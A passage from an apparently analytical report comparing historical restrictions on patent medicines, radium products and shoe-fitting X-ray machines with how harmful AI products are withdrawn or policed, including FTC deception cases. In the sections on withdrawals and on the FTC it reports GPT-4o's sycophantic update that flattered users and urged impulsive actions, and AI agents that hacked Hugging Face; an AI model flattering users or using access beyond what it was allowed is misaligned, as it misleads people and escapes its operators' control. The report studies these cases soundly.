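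It is harder to say what got the 1938 Act passed. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* doubts that the law could have passed without public support. It credits women's groups with protecting the bill's consumer provisions and the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths with pushing it through. But Cavers, who had worked on the bill, recalled in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that over five years there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some law would pass. The fight was over whether it would keep its strong provisions.

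Cavers was closer to events, and his account fits the result of the disaster, a specific requirement to submit evidence of safety before sale. A scandal seems to matter most when a bill is already pending. Bills were pending in 1906, 1937 and 1962. Britain had none when doctors published *Secret Remedies* in 1909, and the exposure led to no law for decades.

The Radithor case is evidence against crediting the press with these withdrawals. The Federal Trade Commission had already issued its complaint, and Bailey's company had probably closed, before any newspaper reported that Byers was ill. Coverage of the dial painters may have helped, but newspapers did not campaign against Radithor.

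The patent medicine trade could outlast the laws reformers won. Young's *The Medical Messiahs* notes that many people expected the 1906 Act to end harmful remedies, yet the book's cases run into the mid-1960s. They include Marmola, the weight-loss pill at issue in the *Raladam* decision.

Historians also disagree about whether the reformers chose the right methods. In *Claudia Clark's Radium Girls*, a review of Clark's history of the dial painters, the physician Sherry Baron faults the Consumers' League for relying on lawsuits, lobbying and middle-class allies when it might have organised the workers. She points out that miners' strikes came before the federal workplace safety laws of around 1970. Her criticism is fair for the League's 1926 compensation law, which helped almost nobody. But there were only about 2,000 dial painters in the country between 1917 and 1927, and Baron concedes that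 it would have been hard to interest the unions of the time in them.

### Regulators

The strongest case for crediting regulators is medicines after 1962. The FDA's review of older drugs rejected more than a thousand products, more than anything else removed in the three histories.

Officials were slow to act on luminous paint, at least in the early years. Baron reports that a health officer, Lenore Young, documented five suspicious cases among the Orange painters, two of them fatal, and passed her findings to the state Labor Department. She said at the time that she lacked the resources to do more, but later admitted that she had also feared the company would stop cooperating with her and the city as they investigated other complaints against it. Young then went to Katherine Wiley of the Consumers' League, told her that the authorities were hesitating and urged the League to keep pressing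 them.

According to Daugherty, the FDA could act only against claims on a product's label, and Bailey kept his outrageous claims for Radithor off the packaging. The agency was probably no less zealous in the 1920s than in the 1970s, but in the 1920s it had to build a case against each seller, while in the 1970s it could wait for sellers to make the case for their products.

The historian Maria Rentetzi instead emphasizes the American industry, which produced 80% of the world's radium by the 1920s, according to her University of Pittsburgh Press history. Bud, in *Maria Rentetzi, Seduced by Radium*, calls radium's commercial career a distinctively American story, because many European countries controlled its supply and use more closely. Weak regulation helps explain why Americans could buy so many radium products, but it explains less well when those products disappeared. Europe's monopolies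 existed to save radium for doctors and laboratories, and German doctors were still injecting a form of it in 1975.

### Courts

The dial painters' lawsuit is the best evidence that courts helped. It gave newspapers a court date to report on and won five women a settlement. A decade later, dial painters in Illinois also won compensation.

Sellers and employers won the leading court decisions. In *Johnson* (1911), a patent medicine case, the Supreme Court ruled that the 1906 Act did not cover claims of cure. *Raladam* (1931) limited the Federal Trade Commission to protecting competitors, and the *La Porte* ruling (1935) left painters unable to sue if they fell ill too late. Congress changed the law in response to *Johnson* about a year later and to *Raladam* seven years later. Where judges helped remove bad medicines, as with the antibiotic Panalba, they were applying a statute that already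 put the burden of proof on the maker.

### Substitutes and falling demand

Radium paint is the best example of a substitute ending a use, because tritium replaced it, apparently without a national ban. Much the same happened in hospitals, where *Substance of the sun*, a dissertation on radium medicines, reports that artificial isotopes proved cheaper and more effective than radium. It also reports that the stronger laws of the late 1930s helped push radioactive products off the market. Those laws may have removed the remaining products, but Radithor and Bailey's next three radium companies had all failed before Congress passed the laws.

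Good substitutes did much less to displace patent medicines. Diabetics could get insulin when Banbar was on sale, and Young describes two brothers, Charles Frederick and Peter Kaadt, who treated diabetics with vinegar and saltpetre. Dudley LeBlanc, a Louisiana state senator, was still putting on medicine shows for a tonic called Hadacol in the 1950s. A watchmaker can see which paint glows longer, but a sick person often can't tell which medicine works, a difficulty Troesken's model describes.

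Replacement also came too late to save many dial painters, because the end of lip-pointing had stopped most new injuries some forty years earlier.

### Who the victims were

Byers was rich and well known, the dial painters were young women working for wages, and buyers of patent medicines were unknown to the public. But Byers's status may not be why his case led to legal action.

A victim's social standing seems to have affected how quickly people believed them. Doctors exhumed Amelia Maggia, a dial painter whose death certificate listed syphilis as the cause, five years after she died, while a federal attorney was at Byers's bedside within two years of his first symptoms. According to HistoryNet, Frederick Flinn diagnosed Byers's radium poisoning. Flinn had once assured the painter Grace Fryer that she was healthy, but he was working for her former employer then, and he had changed his mind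 about the paint by the time he diagnosed Byers. Much of Byers's advantage was timing, because he fell ill after doctors had learned from the painters what to look for.

Reformers had to build some of the public sympathy for the painters. Baron says most of the women came from moderately well-off working-class families and earned $20 to $24 a week, when the median wage for women in New Jersey was $15. The League nevertheless presented them as pathetic victims who would never marry or raise children, but Clark found that the women did not see themselves that way.

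A victim's social standing explains much less about how the law responded. Byers's illness did not start the Commission's case against Bailey, and his death did not by itself change any statute. The victims of Elixir Sulfanilamide were almost all unknown to the public, yet Congress responded to their deaths with the safety test in the 1938 Act. They had died within weeks of one another from a single product, and nobody could seriously dispute the cause.

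### A test on the shoe-fitting fluoroscope

The shoe-fitting fluoroscope was an X-ray machine in a wooden cabinet. Customers put their feet into an opening near the floor and looked through a viewing port at their bones inside the shoes, while a parent and the salesman looked through two other ports. According to ORAU's *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)*, the Boston physician Jacob Lowe has the best claim to have invented it. He had X-rayed soldiers' feet through their boots during the First World War, and showed a version for shops at a retailers' convention in 1920. By the early 1950s about 10,000 machines were in use in the United States, 3,000 in Britain and 1,000 in Canada.

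The explanations so far were drawn from other cases, so this machine is a modest test of them. Going by the three earlier cases, it should have lasted a very long time, because its customers were anonymous and any cancer would have appeared years later and been indistinguishable from other cancers. ORAU knows of no reported injury to a customer, and the known victims worked in the trade. A saleswoman who used the machine 10 to 20 times a day for ten years developed dermatitis on her hands, and a shoe model lost a leg after a severe radiation burn.

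Objections may have begun as early as 1924. Clarence Karrer, whose father sold X-ray equipment in Milwaukee, said that radiologists asked him to stop selling the machines because they "lowered the dignity of the profession", not because they were dangerous. He stopped, but a colleague left and patented the device. The story rests on a 1978 letter about a chance meeting.

In 1946 the American Standards Association set safety limits of 2 roentgens (a unit of X-ray exposure) to the feet in a five-second viewing and twelve viewings a year for a child. Charles Williams of Harvard then measured twelve working machines. The table shows his results, and others that ORAU collected, converted to a five-second viewing.

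| Source of the figure | Roentgens to the feet in five seconds |
|---|---|
| 1946 standard | 2 |
| Measurements from the late 1940s | 1.8 to 3.5 |
| Detroit survey, 1948 | 1.3 to 6.3 |
| Williams, 1949 | 2.5 to 29 |

Even the lowest of Williams's readings broke the standard, and the most common setting on the timer was twenty seconds, not five.

Williams published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 1 September 1949, beside an article by his Harvard colleague Louis Hempelmann on the dangers to children's feet, skin and bone marrow. In *Baring the Sole* (2000), the historians Jacalyn Duffin and Charles Hayter treat the two articles as landmarks. The US Public Health Service published Van Allen's *Hazards of shoe-fitting fluoroscopes* in 1951, and by the early 1950s the American College of Surgeons and the American College of Radiology had issued warnings.

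The manufacturers responded much as the medicine makers had after 1906. Because rules differed from place to place, they asked a body of government industrial hygienists for a single standard, got one in 1950 and advertised that their machines met it.

Local rules tightened anyway. Milwaukee regulated shoe-fitting fluoroscopes in November 1950, the District of Columbia allowed only licensed physiotherapists to operate them, and Massachusetts later required a physician. Pennsylvania passed the first state ban in 1957. Sources give different totals for the state bans. Wisconsin 101's *The Rise and Fall of Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscopes* gives 34 by 1960. Lawrence (2008) gives 33 by 1970, as does AuntMinnie's *FDA reviews history of 'shoe-fitting fluoroscope'* (2017), which reports the work of an FDA historian. The later figure is probably more reliable because it accounts for all fifty states, with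 restrictions in the other 17. The FDA never acted, since it had no authority over such devices until 1971.

Wisconsin 101 argues that the bans mattered less than a change in customers' attitudes. Once people had heard about radiation, a shoe-fitting machine that used to draw parents into the shop was more likely to put them off. *Radiation as a Public Health Problem*, a December 1957 speech by Price, a senior Public Health Service official, supports part of this. Price said that the machine had "absolutely no practical purpose" and that shop owners seldom minded removing it once they knew the facts. He thought the machines survived mainly because too few people had the time and knowledge to inform the owners. If he was right, officials got many of the machines removed, but by persuasion more than by law. Price also observed that the public's worry about radiation centred on weapons tests,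 so bomb fallout may have frightened shoppers more than any article about shoes. ORAU adds pressure from insurance companies, which seems to be the closest the courts came to playing a part.

Comparison with Britain and Canada gives some idea of what the American bans on shoe-fitting X-ray machines added. Duffin and Hayter found no legislation against the machines in either country, and a few were still in use in both in 1970. In the United States they were gone by the mid-1960s, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Here's Looking at You, Kids*. American law may therefore have ended their use several years sooner, though most British and Canadian shops evidently gave up their machines without a ban. Museum of Quackery's *Shoe Fitting X-Ray Device* does describe a machine that a department store in Madison, West Virginia, was still using in 1981, against state law.

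The prediction was mostly wrong. American shops had largely abandoned the fluoroscope little more than a decade after the 1949 articles, without a famous victim, a mass poisoning or a major lawsuit. Price had said that people usually act on a danger only after it has done obvious damage, but in this case they acted sooner.

The most likely reason is that the shops had little to lose. Duffin and Hayter call the fluoroscope "an elaborate form of advertising", and in at least one survey the salesmen agreed. The sliding metal measure that Smithsonian Magazine's *Better Feet Through Radiation* says replaced it dates from the 1920s and had been used alongside it for decades. By the time shops gave up the fluoroscope, its value as an attraction had fallen.

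The seller's stake also fits the earlier cases fairly well. Medicine makers' whole business was their brands, and the trade fought for half a century. U.S. Radium had military customers and kept selling paint. Bailey owned little besides a name and a stock of radium water, so he moved on. But this idea came from the fluoroscope case, so that case can't also be used to test it.

### Few cases, all of them restricted

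This report covers these four products because each was eventually restricted in some way. Comparing them can suggest why some were restricted faster than others, but it can't show what makes restriction likely, because the sample includes no product that survived the same kind of attack.

Alice Hamilton and the *New York World* campaigned against leaded petrol in the mid-1920s, after it had killed refinery workers and shortly before they took up the dial painters' cause. Sales stopped for about a year, resumed in 1926 and continued for roughly half a century before American regulators began to phase out the lead. Looking only at the dial painters' case would therefore overstate how well the same campaigners' methods worked.

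The comparison also has seven possible causes (the rows) and only three cases (the columns), so a determined reader could make almost any row explain the outcome. The cases are not independent either. U.S. Radium employed the painters and, according to the Commission, supplied Bailey, and the X-ray specialist who recognised Byers's illness had already seen it in dial painters. The two radium histories are in some respects a single case, and the fear of radiation they helped create may have reached the shoe shops as well.

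## The view that buyers and users will drop bad AI uses

Most British and Canadian shoe shops seem to have given up their X-ray machines without a ban, and bad uses of AI could disappear in the same way. On this view, organisations stop paying for tools that fail, developers withdraw products that embarrass them, and nobody needs a new law.

This view fits AI better than it fit medicine. An insurer that buys software to sort its post can compare the software's sorting with its clerks' earlier work. Many AI products also run on the developer's own computers, so the developer can withdraw one from every customer at once. FDA inspectors had to go door to door to recover Elixir Sulfanilamide, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, needed about 24 hours to remove a faulty version of its model GPT-4o.

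Law is much slower. Sixteen years passed between Senator Paddock's bill and the 1906 Act, and five years later the Supreme Court narrowed the Act's ban on false statements. A defender of the view can add that a firm that drops a bad tool can try a better one next year, while a legal ban may stay in force after the fault that prompted it is fixed.

### Public agencies that cancelled systems

The fullest early record covers governments. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. This software helps officials make decisions or makes the decisions for them, for example by scoring benefit claims for signs of fraud. The researchers asked experts in each country for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites. They finished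 collecting cases in September 2020, so the list predates ChatGPT.

They noted every factor that seemed to have contributed to a cancellation, which gives 147 entries for the 61 systems.

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical press investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The agency worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
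| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 |

The first row supports the view, since in half the cases officials had come to doubt that the system worked. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, invited outsiders to review PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, and dropped it partly because of their findings.

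Officials seldom acted early. Only 12 of the systems ended in development or after a trial. Another 31 were already in use, and 18 of those ended after a government review or a legal challenge. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, many of them on police facial recognition, so no buyer had tried the product and rejected it. Nine of the 19 legal actions were city council bans.

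The search method probably undercounts systems that buyers dropped quietly, because a system that reaches the newspapers is easier to find than a contract an agency let lapse without telling anyone. Readers can't calculate a cancellation rate from the list either, because few governments publish registers of the systems they use, and nobody knows how many poor ones are still running.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 24 of which had succeeded by the time of writing. The researchers chose varied and well-documented cases, so the 60% figure doesn't show how often such campaigns succeed in general. Some owners gave up a system within hours of learning about the harm, while others held out for years. An American organisation for people with eating disorders dropped its chatbot, Tessa, while Jordan was still using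 Takaful, an algorithm that allocates cash payments.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied abandonment for any reason, including before launch. They drew six groups of reasons from earlier literature: ethical concerns, feedback from the people involved, technical difficulties, organisational dynamics, lack of resources, and legal worries. They then examined cases from a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners, and found that the reasons were diverse and often had nothing to do with ethics. Their full list includes poor data, the cost of computing and customers who did not want the product.

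This is probably the best evidence for the view, because it means organisations drop AI systems for ordinary business reasons, without waiting for a campaign. The same finding also limits the view, because nobody has a business reason to drop a harmful system that is cheap, popular and useful to its owner. Chappidi and Singh point out that business reasons can also end good systems.

### Products that companies withdrew

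OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Users objected first, with VentureBeat (2025) reporting widespread complaints that ChatGPT was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas, and AI experts and former executives joined them. OpenAI's staff were also watching the early feedback, and by that Sunday they had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. No lawsuit or regulator seems to have played a part.

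Character.AI, whose users design chatbot characters and talk to them, faced lawsuits before it restricted use by minors. In 2024 a mother in Florida said that her 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming obsessed with its chatbots, and the parents of two other children also made claims against the company. That year people found chatbots on the site that impersonated two dead British teenagers. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 from 25 November.

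By then regulators and lawmakers were involved as well, so it is hard to call this a case in which no law was needed. Engadget's *Character.AI to ban teens from talking to its chatbots* notes that the Federal Trade Commission had recently opened an inquiry into seven companies, including Character.AI. Two US senators had proposed a ban on companion chatbots for minors the day before the announcement, according to SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025). Character.AI itself cited news reports and questions from regulators. Andy Burrows runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity in memory of one of the teenagers whom the chatbots had impersonated. He said in the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* that the company seemed to be acting "before regulators make them".

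SiliconANGLE expected about 10% of the company's 20 million users to leave. That is probably too high, because minors could still make videos with the characters. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, confirms that only the open-ended conversations ended.

Two withdrawals in July 2026 were much faster. On 7 July Instagram's owner, Meta, launched a feature that let people generate images from public Instagram accounts. It included account holders unless they opted out. Users, including the actor Hannah Einbinder, objected first, and then the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged people to opt out. Meta dropped the feature on 10 July and conceded that it had "missed the mark", Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported for Reuters in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.

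Google then added a tool to Google Earth that generated fake satellite images with a click, and removed it a day later. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) credits the removal to objections from journalists, media-literacy experts and investigators who use satellite pictures to check news footage. Google said it was working on "stronger guardrails" (Michigan Public, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026), so the tool may return. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) treats the two cases as part of a wider backlash and notes that a European requirement to label AI content was about to take effect.

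The companies that reversed quickly had little to lose. Both image tools were only days old, and OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o ready to put back. Character.AI had more to lose, conversations with perhaps two million people, and it acted the year after the first lawsuits. This fits the pattern in the shoe shops, which gave up little by removing the fluoroscope. These cases are weak evidence, though, because news coverage usually misses the harmful features that companies quietly keep.

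Users can also resist the withdrawal of an AI model. In August 2025 OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Angry users demanded GPT-4o back, and within days the company promised to restore it. OpenAI (2026) explains that some paying subscribers preferred its warmth and wanted more time to move their work to another model. The company announced a second retirement only in January 2026, when just 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That may still have been about half a million people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were protesting again before OpenAI retired the model on 13 February.

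OpenAI had already replaced the flattering April version by the time users fought to keep the model. Even so, the episode shows that a company can face more pressure to keep a product than to withdraw it. Newspapers faced similar pressure when they depended on patent medicine advertising.

### People who cannot cancel

The public systems in Redden and colleagues' study show a gap in this view. An agency buys the software, but the harm falls on the people being scored, who cannot go elsewhere. Buyers of luminous watches were in a similar position to the agency, because they got a watch that glowed while the paint injured other people.

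Australia's automated system for finding overpaid benefits, known as robodebt, ran for nearly four years. It wrongly told many people that they owed the government money and left them to prove otherwise. Michigan's MiDAS, which looked for fraud in unemployment claims, put the same burden on claimants. According to Redden and colleagues, both systems continued for years after reviews, press coverage and legal challenges had shown that they were ruining lives. Agencies may have been slow to see these systems as failures partly because a wrongful debt looks like recovered money until someone contests it.

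Johnson and colleagues describe a similar case in Arkansas, where the state introduced an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care to give disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Many lost hours they depended on, and nobody in the state government could explain why. One of them wrote to officials asking them to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessors. Arkansas abandoned it only after three years, a legal campaign and a state court ruling.

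A defender of the view could answer that non-customers can still embarrass a company. Some who objected to Meta's feature had never used it, and the investigators who attacked the Google Earth tool were worried about other people's fakes. But these critics could see the product and had a union or a large audience behind them. Benefit claimants often cannot see the system and lack that kind of support. In many of Redden and colleagues' cases, hardly anyone outside the agency knew a system existed until journalists reported on it.

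### Advice that users cannot check

The view is also weak where the user is the buyer and nobody else is harmed. Like a patent medicine, a chatbot's advice on health, law or a troubled marriage is often a credence good, meaning that the buyer can't easily judge its quality even after using it. Someone whom a chatbot tells that a cough doesn't need a doctor will usually recover anyway and may credit the chatbot.

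OpenAI's account of the April update shows how relying on users' reactions to this kind of product can mislead a company. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and launched because users had responded well. It had also begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI now thinks these ratings can favour agreeable answers, so users' preferences probably helped cause the flattery.

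Other users then reported the problem, which supports the view. But this flattery was crude enough for people to notice and joke about, and a subtler version might have kept its good ratings for much longer. In response, OpenAI decided to rely less on ratings and promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user tests look good.

Honest competitors may not solve the problem either. Troesken argues that honest doctors were at a disadvantage against patent medicine sellers. A doctor would tell a patient with kidney disease that it was incurable, while a seller would promise a cure. A patient who could not judge either of them had little reason to prefer the doctor. A chatbot that admits it cannot tell whether a mole is dangerous is at the same disadvantage against one that reassures the user.

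Testimonials for AI products are no more reliable than they were for Banbar. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. That may well be true, but neither the user nor OpenAI could easily know how those months would have gone without the model.

Pricing can make failure even less likely to drive users away. In Troesken's model, a patient stops buying only when the price exceeds what her remaining hope is worth. Under a flat monthly subscription, one more question costs nothing, so by his formula a user would never stop asking. In *Computational Quackery*, the blogger arendt compares the indiscriminate use of language models to the radium craze and says that companies are cutting back now that developers charge by usage. The blogger names no company that has done so and also wants regulation. Charging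 by usage could plausibly have this effect, but it would also discourage good uses that are expensive to run.

Much of Troesken's mechanism does not carry over to AI. He assumes that no medicine ever works, so repeat buying means the last medicine failed. A programmer, however, goes back to a coding tool because the last program ran. When a program crashes, the programmer usually finds out quickly and can try a rival tool the same day. For tasks like this, users are more like the ordinary customer in Troesken's comparison, who gives up after a few failures.

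Makers of patent medicines launched new brands partly so that buyers would disregard the failures they had seen. A new version of a chatbot can also lead users to disregard earlier failures, but they have better reason to, because the new version often is an improvement.

Users may find it hard to drop a bad use of AI when the same general-purpose model also does useful work. A woman who has watched a chatbot repair her spreadsheet has good evidence that it can do that, but she may also take it as evidence that the chatbot can interpret her blood test. In much the same way, honest praise for sarsaparilla helped sell it to patients it couldn't help. She also pays one subscription for everything, so even if she came to distrust the chatbot's medical answers, she would probably keep paying for its help with spreadsheets, and the developer would lose no money.

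## The view that false claims about AI should be policed

People who cannot judge a chatbot's medical answers have to rely partly on what its seller tells them. Some critics therefore argue that much harmful AI is oversold, and that regulators can deal with it by policing sellers' claims under existing laws against deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took this approach against Radithor in 1931, and it has much stronger powers now.

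### The snake oil argument

Snake oil was a patent medicine. Clark Stanley, who sold the best-known American brand, paid a $20 fine in 1916 after government chemists found that his liniment was mostly mineral oil. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, borrowed the term in November 2019 for a talk called *How to Recognize AI Snake Oil*. One of his examples was hiring software whose makers claimed to rate job applicants from a thirty-second video.

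Narayanan accepted that AI was rapidly getting better at recognising faces, speech and signs of disease in scans. He objected to software said to predict how people's lives will go, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. His main evidence was a contest in which 160 research teams received thousands of facts about each of several thousand American families and tried to predict how each family would be faring when its child was fifteen. The best entries barely beat a simple formula that used four facts.

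He and Sayash Kapoor, also at Princeton, expanded the argument in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which defines snake oil as AI that does not and cannot work as advertised. ChatGPT had appeared by then, and they judged AI that generates text and images to be useful, though unreliable and prone to hype. Predictive AI remained their main target. One of their examples is a tool sold by Epic, which makes hospital record systems, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When University of Michigan researchers tested it on their hospital's patients, it missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis.

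In April 2025 the two published an essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity. They expect AI to change the world, but over decades, because organisations adapt slowly. This emphasis is quite different from snake oil, and they renamed their newsletter after the essay that year. The change makes sense, because better models have made many boasts about chatbots true or nearly true, and a list of things AI cannot do goes out of date quickly. The argument about prediction should last longer, because the available data contain little information about a person's future, and a better model cannot find information that is not there. Still, the families contest took place before current models existed, so the result needs testing again.

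### What the FTC requires of a claim

The FTC can act against an oversold product without proving that the seller lied. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. It ruled in 1972, in a case about a sunburn spray, that a seller needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

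Banbar's promoter beat the 1912 fraud test because he might have believed in his horsetail extract. Today he would have to produce evidence, as drug makers have had to since 1962. But a drug maker without evidence cannot sell the drug, while an AI company without evidence usually only has to stop making the claim.

### The cases since 2024

On 25 September 2024 the FTC (2024) announced five cases as part of Operation AI Comply. The best known was against DoNotPay, a subscription service that, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024), called itself "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised "ironclad" documents. EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) describes the main charge, that the company had not tested whether its chatbot did as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, according to the marketing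 news site PPC Land. The final order, issued in January 2025, requires the company to warn past subscribers about the service's limits and bars it from advertising, without evidence, that the service performs like a real lawyer. DoNotPay can still sell the service.

Three of the other cases, against Ecommerce Empire Builders, Ascend Ecom and FBA Machine, concerned businesses that AI would supposedly run at a profit for the buyer. The FTC alleged that Ecommerce Empire Builders charged almost $2,000 for training and tens of thousands of dollars for a ready-made online shop, and that Ascend Ecom's customers lost at least $25 million. Skadden's *New FTC Initiative Targets Deceptive AI Claims and a Generative AI Service* (2024) reports that federal courts temporarily halted all three schemes and put receivers in charge. A later update to Werner's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes*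 (2024) adds that the agency had won permanent bans against the operators by August 2025. The FTC needed no expertise in AI to bring these cases, because it only had to show that the promised profits never came.

Later cases focused more on how well the product worked. In November 2024 the FTC settled with Evolv, which had sold schools scanners that supposedly used AI to spot weapons and ignore harmless objects. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. The settlement barred unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel their contracts.

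Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was only 53% accurate on general writing, little better than chance. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that Workado had trained the tool almost exclusively on academic writing. Under the final order of August 2025, the company can make accuracy claims only with "competent and reliable evidence". It must keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the agency every year for four years, whereas Bailey had to file a single report within thirty days.

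Cox Media Group told advertisers that its "Active Listening" service used AI to target people based on conversations their phones and other devices picked up. Quartz (2026) reports that the company was actually reselling email lists from data brokers. Cox agreed to pay $880,000, and two partner firms agreed to pay $25,000 each. The FTC (2026) made the orders final in August.

DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts the Cox action as the FTC's thirteenth since 2024 against exaggerated claims about AI. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses. Protecting a business or a school can also protect people who never chose the product, such as the students who walked through Evolv's scanners. It does much less for someone at home who asks a chatbot about a lump.

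### Changing priorities

Critics of relying on the FTC point out that its priorities change with its members, and the 2024 case against Rytr is their best evidence. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could write customer reviews, among other things. The FTC alleged that Rytr had given others the means to deceive shoppers, and that offering a service to generate reviews without regard for accuracy was unfair. It did not accuse the company of lying about the tool. In December 2024 the Commission approved an order that, unlike DoNotPay's, took a use of AI off the market, by barring Rytr from offering any service for writing reviews or testimonials.

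Andrew Ferguson, then a dissenting commissioner, became chairman the following month. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told the agency to review its past orders and set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The Rytr order was the first it set aside, on 22 December 2025, according to Inside Privacy.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also gives legal reasons for dropping the order against Rytr. A company can be liable for supplying the means of deception if it provides misleading sales material, sells something inherently deceptive, or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to deceive. The complaint showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it did not allege that anyone had published a false one. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. Ferguson had argued that the theory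 would equally condemn makers of pencils and typewriters.

The missing allegation was a real gap, but the suspicion was plausible, because a user who generates thousands of reviews has probably not bought thousands of products.

Supporters of claim control can reply that most of the programme survived. The FTC gave up a restriction on a product but kept its restrictions on claims. When it set aside the Rytr order, it cited the DoNotPay order with approval. It had made the Workado order final four months earlier, also under Ferguson, and it finished the Cox case the following year. The law firm Benesch describes the campaign as continuing under the new administration.

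A power to police claims can also be extended in ways its supporters dislike. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. Its theory, as Fentonmiller (2026) explains in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, is that customers expect the most accurate answers because companies market chatbots as helpful, so a company deceives them if it steers answers towards an undisclosed aim. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the FTC's warning also covered companies that alter answers to comply with laws in Colorado and other states.

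Fentonmiller objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government must not make itself the arbiter of truth. The critics have the stronger argument. Anyone could check Workado's claim of 98% accuracy by testing the tool, but no comparable test shows whether a chatbot's answer to a disputed question has been steered.

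By the autumn the FTC was looking beyond advertising. OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that Ferguson responded on 25 September that existing law already applies and that a company cannot blame its tools for following its instructions. Five days later, BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported an industry-wide investigation into dangers to consumers. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the FTC can enforce the safety commitments leading developers made at the White House that week. A company that publicly promises a safeguard and does not provide it has made a false claim, so voluntary commitments give the agency more claims to police.

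### A chatbot sold as a therapist

Suppose a company charges $30 a month for "your AI therapist" and the FTC imposes an order modelled on the one against Radithor. The table applies that order's main prohibitions to the company.

| Bailey had to stop | The chatbot's seller could no longer | The seller could still |
|---|---|---|
| Calling Radithor the climax of thirty years' scientific work | Call the chatbot the greatest advance in the history of therapy | Call it the company's newest model |
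| Claiming that it relieved a long list of conditions | Claim that it relieves depression, anxiety or trauma | Invite people to talk about their day |
| Using doctors' statements about other treatments without disclosing this | Present studies of other chatbots as if they were about this one | Cite the same studies with a plain note that they tested something else |
| Using doctors' statements not based on clinical experience with Radithor | Print praise from a psychologist who had only seen a demonstration | Print praise from one who had used it with patients |
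| Publishing advertising under the name of someone who had not written it | Sign AI-written articles with a therapist's name | Publish them under the company's name |
| Calling his firm a laboratory | Call itself a clinic | Use a name that does not suggest one |
| Claiming that it was harmless | Call the chatbot safe | Say nothing about risk |

Nothing in the last column requires any change to the chatbot. The company could relabel the same model "a companion to talk to" and sell it at the same price, and someone who told it about suicidal thoughts would get the same reply as before. Fewer people might sign up for treatment, but it is hard to guess how many fewer. Radithor's history does not help with that estimate, because Bailey had apparently stopped making it before the order.

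A modern order would do more than the one against Bailey. Under the 1938 Wheeler-Lea Act, an advertisement can be false because it leaves out a likely danger, so the seller might have to print a warning. The FTC could also make the company write to existing customers, as it did with DoNotPay and Workado, which Bailey never had to do. The seller could make the claim about depression again if a good trial supported it. Such a trial is feasible. In 2025 Dartmouth researchers published a randomised trial in which symptoms of depression improved more among users of a chatbot called Therabot than among people on a waiting list.

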